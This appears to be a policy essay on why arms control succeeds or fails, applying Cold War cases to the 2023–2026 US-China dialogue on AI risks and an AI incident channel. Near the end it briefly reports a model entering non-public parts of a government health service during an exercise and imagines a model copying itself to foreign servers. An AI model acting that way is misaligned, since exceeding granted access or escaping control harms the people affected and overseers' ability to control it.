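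Agreements that did not limit the arsenals lasted longer. The hotline, the 1963 test ban, the 1971 accident agreement and a 1988 agreement to give notice of long-range missile launches all outlasted the INF Treaty.

In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that states hostile enough to need arms control will not agree to anything useful, while states friendly enough to agree do not need it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, adds that Washington tends to overlook a rival's cheating to protect the negotiations. The INF Treaty offers some support for this, since the United States stayed in it for five years after accusing Russia of breaking it. But Gray's argument doesn't explain why some hostile states manage to agree, as the superpowers did in May 1972, when they gave up nationwide missile defences while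 arming opposite sides in Vietnam. That limit held for 30 years.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Rivals in an arms race could both save money by agreeing in advance on its likely result. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why governments seldom do this. The usual answer, fear of secret cheating, doesn't explain why states keep out the inspectors who could remove that fear. Inspectors who can go anywhere will catch a violation at once, so neither side has to trust the other.

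Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors see too much. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns where its fences, radars and permitted missiles are.

In the model, state B can arm in secret and state A tries to watch it. In each round A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or starts a costly conflict, which may be a war or an arms race. B decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm. Under a deal, A offers B a better share and B does not arm.

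B must expect to lose more by cheating than it gains. If we ignore the small discount on future rounds, this means that

S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k

S is the value a deal saves by avoiding conflict, which A can offer B as a reward. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one round, and τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is B's gain from success, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose, either because A detects the effort or because the new weapons appear.

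Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100. In an arms race, A would get 75, B would get 20, and 5 would be wasted. If B armed in secret and succeeded, it could claim 60, a gain of 40. Each attempt costs 0.1 and has a 5 per cent chance of success, so cheating is worth 1.9 to B (0.05 × 40 − 0.1). A can offer B at most the 5 saved by avoiding the arms race. B therefore keeps the deal if 5 × (0.05 + 0.95τ) is at least 1.9, where τ is A's chance of catching B in each round. That chance must be about 35 per cent or higher, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If A's satellites and spies are good enough to meet it, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors.

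If they are not, B has to allow inspections, and a deal must also meet a security requirement. Suppose inspections raise A's chance of catching B to 40 per cent, but A also learns enough to improve its result in a conflict from 75 to 77, at B's expense. A will keep the deal only if it gets at least 77. B will want at least about 22, which is what it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. Together they need about 99 of the 100 available, so a deal is possible. If the inspectors learn enough to raise A's result to 79, the two sides need about 101, which is more than there is to divide. A would then do better by using what it had learned than by keeping its word, and B, expecting this, refuses the inspections.

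If inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strongly B was tempted to cheat. The inspections would never have to be perfect, because B also gains from avoiding the race.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear bombs with a ban on making it into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, slow and few in number, so inspectors can check the first ban by visiting only those sites. Turning the material into a weapon takes little space and can look like ordinary explosives testing, so to check the second ban, inspectors would have to search many military bases. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) distinguish the difficulty of detecting a weapon that resembles a civilian product, which takes more intrusive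 inspection, from the difficulty of inspecting one that is integrated into the wider economy and armed forces, which exposes more secrets.

The model also complicates Gerard Smith's argument that complete bans are easier to check. A state that secretly builds ten weapons gains far more if its rival has none than if its rival has a hundred, so a complete ban needs closer monitoring than a limit would.

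### How well the trade-off fits the record

The great powers limited battleships in treaties of 1922 and 1930, without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon learn of any new one. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, since a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and conscripts who had gone home were still trained soldiers. Allied inspectors had shown in defeated Germany that such checks were possible, but Britain refused similar inspections because they would have revealed how few weapons it had in store. A cabinet minister called this "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that France would stop relying on British help if it found out.

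Iraq had more to fear from inspectors. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden the weapons. That office also guarded Saddam, and the CIA, which was trying to overthrow him, had placed agents in the inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as proof that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

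By 1951, the CIA had noticed that inspections could expose American secrets, and it advised limiting them even though nothing else could confirm Soviet compliance. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made SALT I possible by letting each side check on the other from outside. The INF Treaty needed inspectors, and the two sides agreed only after negotiators had designed inspections that revealed less. Soviet leaders had also decided by then that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Putin's reasons for suspending New START also fit the theory. He said the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them.

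Coe and Vaynman's comparison of SALT I with a 1964 American proposal to freeze missile numbers is less convincing. They attribute SALT I's success to better satellites. But in 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have preserved that lead. By the time SALT began, the Soviet Union had largely caught up in land-based missiles. Satellites and the missile balance changed in the same few years, so the comparison cannot show which mattered.

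The model also assumes that both sides agree on how a conflict would turn out. If A expects to get 75 from an arms race and B expects 30, they want 105 between them, which is more than there is to divide, and inspections cannot help. Something like this happened with multiple warheads in 1970, when the Pentagon expected to keep its lead and Moscow expected to catch up. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that believes in superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, but that works only if its rival agrees to be inferior.

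### Changes of leader and other upheavals

Coe and Vaynman's theory explains little about when states reach arms control agreements. In a later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman looks for an answer in domestic politics. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that agreements become more likely when a new leader, a cabinet change or public unrest makes outsiders less sure what a government wants.

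This is surprising, because political scientists usually blame uncertainty for wars. Suppose an agreement with strict inspections would bring a state a benefit of 10 if its rival complied and a loss of 5 if its rival tried to cheat. If the state thinks the rival has a 10 per cent chance of complying, it expects to lose 3.5 and rejects the agreement. If a new leader takes over and the chance rises to 50 per cent, it expects to gain 2.5. It still has no reason to trust the rival, so it insists on the inspections. Vaynman calls this path risking. In the other path, hedging, friendly states that become less sure of each other replace an informal understanding with a written agreement and light reporting.

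Her main example is the INF Treaty, which each side negotiated without knowing how far the other had changed. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued in a Miami hotel room about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to keep limits on weapons, and therefore how much inspection the treaty needed. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been writing memos about Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran-Contra scandal.

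Other Cold War agreements fit Vaynman's claim less well. Khrushchev and Kennedy were both well established when they signed the test ban, and Brezhnev had led the Soviet Union for more than seven years when he signed the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union changed leaders three times between November 1982 and March 1985 but signed no major arms treaty in that period. These cases don't refute Vaynman, who claims only an average effect, but they show that upheaval is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement. Her explanation may also fit too many cases, because a country that votes every two years is seldom far from an event that might count as a political shift.

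### Whether governments can treat a danger as humanity's

Other scholars start from the way leaders talk about danger. In the theory of securitisation, a leader who persuades the relevant audience that something threatens survival can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The leader usually claims to be protecting the state. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, extended the theory to leaders who claim to defend something larger, such as a civilization, the free world, socialism or all of humanity. They called this macrosecuritisation.

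Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, used the idea to ask why states so often fail to act against threats to human survival. According to his dissertation abstract, reprinted in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the outcome depends on the great powers because no world authority can act for humanity. If their leaders adopt what he called humanity securitization, which is close to the shared-danger frame, they may reach a consensus. If national securitization prevails, which is close to the adversary frame, they put national power first, and fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the common threat. The stability of the balance of power, the domestic groups the public listens to, and leaders' own beliefs all influence the result. Sears studied atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and artificial intelligence since 2014.

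Sears's friend Haydn Belfield raised two objections in *Nathan Sears* (2023). He doubted that the biological convention was a success, given how the Soviet Union treated it, and asked why limits on missile defence should not count as one. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, judge that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded. Until scholars agree on which cases succeeded, they will have trouble explaining why. Their explanations also risk being circular. If states do too little about a threat, scholars can easily conclude that national thinking prevailed, when the states may have agreed about the danger but found no safe way to inspect each other.

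Sears also treats the two outlooks as competitors. They often were, but rivals could agree without the shared-danger outlook winning, provided the proposal made sense under both. Kennedy called communism repugnant in the same speech in which he asked for a test ban, and Laird accepted the ABM Treaty because he feared Soviet defences.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, is more critical of treating rival states as adversaries. He argues that a national security policy that neglects humanity's survival will eventually fail to keep the nation secure, and calls for a return to common security.

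### The Baruch Plan, Open Skies and the biological convention

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, speaking for the United States, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium mine to the reactor. The authority's staff would run the plants, so any plant under national control would be a violation. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

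Five days later, Andrei Gromyko proposed reversing the steps: states would first ban and destroy atomic weapons, then set up controls, with the veto intact. That September, scientists from both sides agreed that they could find no technical reason why control should be impossible, but this made no difference. In the final vote at the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

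Leaders were not convinced that they shared the danger. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears, draws from this a warning about dangerous technologies in general. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, says that Truman was only half persuaded of international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, armed forces and alliances had come to depend on the bomb. But even if Stalin had been convinced of the danger, he would still have had good reason to refuse international control, because foreign staff would have learned where the country's most important plants were when only the United States could attack them with atomic weapons.

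At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the two countries would exchange plans of their military bases and let each other photograph them from the air. He meant it to reduce fear of surprise attack. Khrushchev told him that it was a scheme for spying. In a sense it was, because Americans knew little about Soviet forces, while Soviet officials could learn a good deal about American ones from newspapers and maps. The photographs would also have shown that the Soviet Union had fewer bombers than it pretended. Eisenhower offered no limit on American weapons in exchange for what Moscow would reveal. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Khrushchev would have accepted the drawbacks of inspection without the savings of an arms deal. Eisenhower sent U-2s to photograph the Soviet Union without its permission in summer 1956, and American satellites did the same from August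 1960.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed even though both governments agreed never to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. Nixon had already given up the American ones in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little need for them. The convention had no inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. After signing, the Soviet Union secretly built what Belfield describes as the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on bad meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth.

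Coe and Vaynman would not expect a deal under those conditions. Washington signed a treaty it could not check because it thought it had little to lose if Moscow cheated. But Coe and Vaynman count a deal only if the parties refrain from arming, so by their definition there was none. The case is consistent with their theory, but it shows that a signed treaty is not enough to establish that rivals cooperated.

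### Seven conditions

The successes and failures suggest seven conditions that helped the superpowers cooperate.

1. Both governments believe that the danger is mutual.
2. Neither expects to win the competition outright.
3. Each can check the other's compliance at a tolerable cost, including the cost in secrets.
4. The two sides can limit the item without first settling the wider rivalry.
5. Few actors control the item.
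6. Domestic supporters include hawks, people who think mainly about the threat from the rival.
7. The two sides have working channels and experts who understand the problem in similar terms.

| Episode | Mutual danger | No outright winner | Checkable | Separable | Few actors | Hawks | Channels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No agreement |
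| Open Skies, 1955 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Moscow refused |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Partly | Lasted |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Ban on multiple warheads, 1970 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No agreement |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted 30 years |
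| Biological convention, 1972 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Moscow cheated |
| Basic Principles, 1972 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Soon ignored |
| SALT II, 1979 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Never ratified |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted 31 years |

Ten cases cannot prove much, especially when whoever fills in the table already knows the outcomes. Several entries are debatable. Admirers of Team B, for instance, would deny that by 1972 Soviet leaders had given up hope of winning. "Partly" often means that one government met the condition and the other did not. The later history of the treaties is a better test, because their texts stayed much the same while the conditions changed.

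### Which conditions look necessary

Verification seems necessary wherever secret cheating would matter. Each side could monitor every limit in the table that lasted. The biological convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. The hotline needed no inspectors because neither side gained anything by secretly failing to answer it. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and by the American account Russia later broke the treaty with a small mobile missile of a kind that is hard to identify from space. The United States still found out, but Russia had become less afraid of being caught, or of how the United States would respond.

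A deal also seems to require that neither side expects to win outright, at least on the weapon in question. American officials who thought they could keep a lead in multiple warheads would not trade it away. Laird and Packard accepted low limits on missile defence when Congress would not pay for a race, but they kept the option to withdraw in case that changed. Bush used that option when he thought Russia could no longer compete. A government's expectation of winning is enough to prevent a deal, even if it is wrong, as the Pentagon's was about warheads.

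Keeping arms control separate from other disputes mattered more for preserving agreements than for reaching them. In 1971, Kissinger and Dobrynin negotiated over Berlin and SALT together, and progress on each helped the other. But limits that depend on good relations will be missing when governments need them most. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chance in the Senate, and the war in Ukraine kept New START inspections from resuming after the Covid-19 pandemic halted them in 2020.

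Before rivals agree to limits, both seem to need to believe that unrestrained competition would leave them worse off, but cost alone may persuade them. The naval powers of 1922 limited battleships largely to save money, without thinking that a shared catastrophe was near. Fear does not reliably produce agreements. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that false alarms and technical failures made Cold War governments much more willing to negotiate. The Cuban crisis did lead to the hotline, but in that confrontation both leaders had felt they were losing control of events. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that nuclear war might well kill them, yet few have named it among their country's biggest problems.

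Whether the important actors take part matters more than how many actors there are. France and China stayed out of the test ban, but it lasted because their arsenals were small. By 2019, China had too many missiles for the United States to ignore. In the United States, support from hawks was nearly essential for any treaty that needed 67 votes in the Senate, but unnecessary for the hotline, which didn't need a Senate vote. In the Soviet Union, a determined leader could overrule the generals, as Brezhnev did over the Vladivostok ceilings.

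Channels and shared expertise seem helpful but not necessary. They provided proposals that governments could use when ready, as Timerbaev's file did in Moscow. But the scientists who agreed in September 1946 changed neither government's position, and governments that want to talk can soon rebuild a channel. After the Soviets walked out in November 1983, the two sides were negotiating again in Geneva within 16 months.

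## 2023 to December 2026: the United States and China begin to talk about AI

New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Three months later the American president agreed to talks with China, by then his country's main rival, on the dangers of advanced AI. Officials in both countries feared that terrorists or criminals would use AI models to attack computer networks or design biological weapons, and that the models might do things their developers could not control. They also expected the country that led in AI to gain military and economic power.

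### From Geneva to Beijing

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping had first agreed to such talks in November 2023, when they met near San Francisco. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, in the only formal session of Biden's presidency. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the readouts, the summaries that each government publishes after a meeting. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but the two governments issued no joint statement and started no joint project. The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American limits on AI chip sales.

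The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials who worked on AI safety. China's foreign ministry put its North America department in charge instead of the agencies that usually negotiate about AI. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing mainly wanted to steady the relationship, as it had through earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a channel for managing specific risks. Chinese technology agencies also attended, so the two governments' aims may have differed less than this suggests.

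Biden and Xi went further at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024. They agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording quoted by the political scientist Lonergan in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). This was easy to promise because neither government had said it wanted a machine to make that decision. The agreement left open how far the officers who advise a president could rely on AI. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov had only a satellite alarm to judge. An officer whose computer also gave plausible reasons for believing the alarm might find it harder to dismiss.

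After Trump returned to office in 2025, his officials dealt with Beijing mainly over chips until he visited the city in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu compares the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and finds that they meant different things by stability, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine.

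Beijing was also the first to announce the AI talks. On 19 May a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump had been less definite on Fox News, where he used the adversary frame when he said it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", then the shared-danger frame a moment later when he said "we want to have some guardrails".

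His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that American models were rapidly becoming more powerful, and that the two countries would discuss how to keep such models away from non-state actors. Xiao Qian, writing for Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, also recommended starting with non-state actors. Terrorists and criminals are a convenient first subject because neither government has to describe the other as the danger or accept limits on its own models.

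### The September agreement

On 20 September, Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, met for about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. They mostly discussed trade, but they also held what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials in charge of tariffs led this dialogue, whereas diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva session.

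The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. They kept export controls on chips out of the arrangement, according to *中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤“暖场”* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网). Phoenix commentator Lü Ningsi noted that the Americans were publicizing a success while the Chinese confirmed only that a dialogue had taken place.

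Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House then published a list of results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
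| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

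"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced that both leaders agreed to use it. The Chinese, however, kept writing "AI". This disagreement is milder than the one over "peaceful coexistence" in 1972, since both governments evidently meant the same technology.

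In a separate account of the leaders' conversation, Beijing added that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could work together to prevent its misuse. China's list of eight results from the summit put the AI talks seventh. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought its working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

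Chinese officials soon described wider aims. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo was asked on 28 September whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, and said the United Nations should be the main channel. A few days later 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, published the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It cited a person close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that in November the two sides would discuss how to grade AI risks, and then which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. The commentary also called for consequences for a government that failed to report, and a larger say for other countries.

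Officials were less forthcoming about the meeting itself. On 8 October a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, would not say when it would take place or whether senior officials would attend, and told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*

### Ten days in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI. They would keep competing, he said, but also had to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

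On Monday 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The restrictions extended to chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organizations can rent computing power. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement on the 16th, Mao said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form exclusive circles, according to 曾's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

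Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that they held hands and briefly hugged. The meeting came three days after the Commerce Department acted. Brezhnev likewise received Nixon in May 1972, two weeks after Nixon mined the ports that Soviet ships were using.

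At the summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to deal with its security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are more compatible than they seem, because a government can oppose worldwide rules and still coordinate with one rival. The main disagreement is over whether to make AI rules for every country through the United Nations, which China wants and the United States doesn't.

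The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also reached an understanding on military AI, according to AsiaOne. He said people should always have a part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He added that competition between the two countries would not affect this. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

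Bessent gave two different standards in one sentence. If the agreement covers any military decision, it rules out the automatic guns on many warships, which can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for an order. If it covers only major actions, a drone may still pick its own targets in a minor one. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The public account of the agreement comes from Bessent, who had an interest in presenting the trip as a success, although Xi's own remarks about human control are consistent with it.

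It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. In September Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and the incident line, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). On 24 November *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Caixin (财新网), still described the next session as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a session by 5 December. They may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the promised session, or missed the date. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

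### The incident channel and the 1963 hotline

Journalists compared the AI incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but much less is public about it than was known about the hotline from the start. The United States and the Soviet Union published the hotline's technical annex when they signed the agreement in 1963.

| | Hotline, 1963 | AI incident channel, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
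| Staffing | Military operators and translators at the Pentagon, day and night | Not public |
| Trigger | The leaders' judgement | Serious incidents, with no public threshold |
| Message format | Written, in the sender's language | Not public |
| Testing | A test message every hour | Not public |
| Recipient | The head of government | Not public |

The governments also have not said what either should do after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. The hotline opened ten weeks after the signing in 1963, but ten weeks after Xi's visit, neither government appears to have announced that the AI channel was in service. They may be keeping the details private or may not have settled them.

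The channel's purpose is closer to that of the accident agreement of September 1971 than to the hotline's. Leaders could use the hotline for any message, while the 1971 agreement listed the events that each side had to report. Such a list is harder to write for AI.

OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. An American official could reasonably decide that this did not concern Beijing. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, Chinese officials might have taken it for espionage. Christopher LaRoche fears this kind of mistake, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The two countries have no shared criteria for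 reporting an incident and no common idea of how to respond, so one could misread a technical failure as an attack.

A further difficulty is that private companies run most of the leading American models, so the government can pass on only what they tell it. This problem did not arise in 1971, when the two governments owned the weapons.

Even a prompt warning helps only if the other side believes it. Suppose a Chinese power grid fails, and Beijing thinks it equally likely that an American model caused the failure by accident or that Washington attacked. Washington reports an accident. If an innocent American government would send that message 90 per cent of the time, and a guilty one would send it 60 per cent of the time as a cover story, Beijing should raise its estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 to 60 per cent. If Beijing could check the details, and a guilty government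 would therefore lie only 10 per cent of the time, the message should raise that estimate to 90 per cent. Johnson's message about the American carriers worked in 1967 because Moscow could check it with its own ships.

### Calls that China did not take

Washington and Beijing agreed on a direct line between their leaders in 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. These lines have a much worse record than the one between Washington and Moscow.

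In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. Ambassador Joseph Prueher, a retired American admiral, spent hours trying to find a senior Chinese officer who would take his call. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotline with China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

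These calls went unanswered partly because Chinese officers seldom have the authority to speak for their government before the party leadership has settled its position, not because the equipment was faulty. Many American analysts also think Beijing does not want crises to become too safe, because American forces would then worry less about operating ships and aircraft near China's coast. On this view, Beijing applies pressure by leaving calls unanswered. Kosygin and Johnson also used their line to apply pressure, but they did so by sending messages.

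An alert about a runaway model may get a better response than a call about a balloon, because the recipient has an obvious reason to want the information and doesn't have to negotiate on the spot. A written message that needs no immediate answer would suit Chinese procedure better than a telephone call.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, look for a model in the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which U.S. and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude that the two countries can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. China suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed them in 2024. A regular dialogue can therefore survive a political crisis, but it may stop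 during the crisis, when the two sides most need it.

### Confidence-building or arms control

Lonergan published her assessment on 6 November, between the two autumn summits. She argued that the September arrangements were not arms control, because they would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them, and had no means of verification or enforcement. She proposed judging them as confidence-building measures, which might still lower the risk of accidental escalation.

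In her view both governments face a trade-off. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China aims in its latest five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Both also worry about what AI could do to nuclear stability. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI might deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. But Chinese leaders also see AI as a threat to Communist Party rule. An American official may call a model dangerous because it helps someone make a pathogen, and a Chinese official may do so because it spreads political dissent.

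Her classification fits the September agreement well, but it fits the Shenzhen understanding, which came two weeks after she wrote, less well. Arms control includes agreed limits on how states use weapons. A promise to launch no major operation without human involvement is such a limit, as was the November 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. But neither government can see whether the other is keeping these promises, so they resemble the Basic Principles of 1972 more than the ABM Treaty.

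### Too weak, or too generous

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the arrangement has too little administrative capacity behind it. Each government needs agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize a response. Without them, the leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process". The hotline proved useful even though it was only a channel, but Johnson and Kosygin both understood what an aircraft carrier was. A president who learns that a Chinese model has copied itself to foreign servers will need specialists who can explain what that means and who already know what to ask.

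Others want the talks to restrain the technology. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. The Center for American Progress wanted the September meeting to take up "pacing the frontier", meaning limits on how fast companies develop the most advanced models. It warned that key groups might not engage with the idea unless at least one of the two governments showed interest. It argued that the talks required mutual self-interest, not mutual trust, which was also Schelling and Halperin's view of nuclear arms control.

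Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* rejects McGuire's goal for now because that goal treats the talks as an arms control negotiation. It also considers it premature for the governments to define red lines for AI in cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation, as the analyst Paul Triolo proposed. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, suggested starting with technical information that gives away nothing sensitive. His caution suits two governments that have not yet said who will answer the hotline. But it would be a weak reason to leave the reporting threshold undefined, since the United States and the Soviet Union defined theirs in 1971 while they were still arming against each other.

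The opposite complaint is that the United States is giving too much away. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) urged the administration to avoid strategic concessions to Beijing. Trump's remark that guardrails are hard to combine with competition also suggests reluctance to make concessions, because an American leader who believes he is winning has little reason to slow down.

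The more concrete worry is that the talks could give away sensitive information. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon reveals which steps of the work are hard, and a report of an incident inside a laboratory may reveal to a rival what an unreleased model can do. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials saw an advantage in this exposure, saying the talks would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. The talks could expose both sides, and the side with more to hide would then have more to lose. It is hard to say which side that is, because American laboratories have the stronger models but also publish a great deal about them.

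Critics can also object that Bessent and He handle tariffs as well as AI. Beijing has objected to the chip controls since Geneva, so it may eventually ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety. By early December it had not got them. The administration kept the controls off the agenda in September and tightened them in November. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese commentators saw the talks as a sign that Washington feared losing its lead, and predicted that it would tighten its controls whatever happened in the dialogue. Sceptics in Beijing, like those in Washington, could therefore ask what their country was getting for telling its rival about its accidents.

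## Which Cold War conditions hold for advanced AI

The seven conditions drawn from the Cold War cases give a rough way to judge how far the two governments could cooperate. Limiting the building of advanced models would require nearly all seven, as the ABM Treaty did, while exchanging incident reports would require far fewer, as the hotline did.

| Condition | Limits on building advanced models | Narrower steps, such as incident reports |
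|---|---|---|
| Both believe the danger is mutual | Holds in part | Holds |
| Neither expects to win outright | Fails | Not needed |
| Each can check the other at a tolerable cost | Holds in part | Holds in part |
| Separable from the wider rivalry | Fails | Holds |
| Few actors control the item | Holds in part | Holds in part |
| Hawks support it | Fails | Holds in part |
| Working channels and shared expertise | Holds in part | Holds in part |

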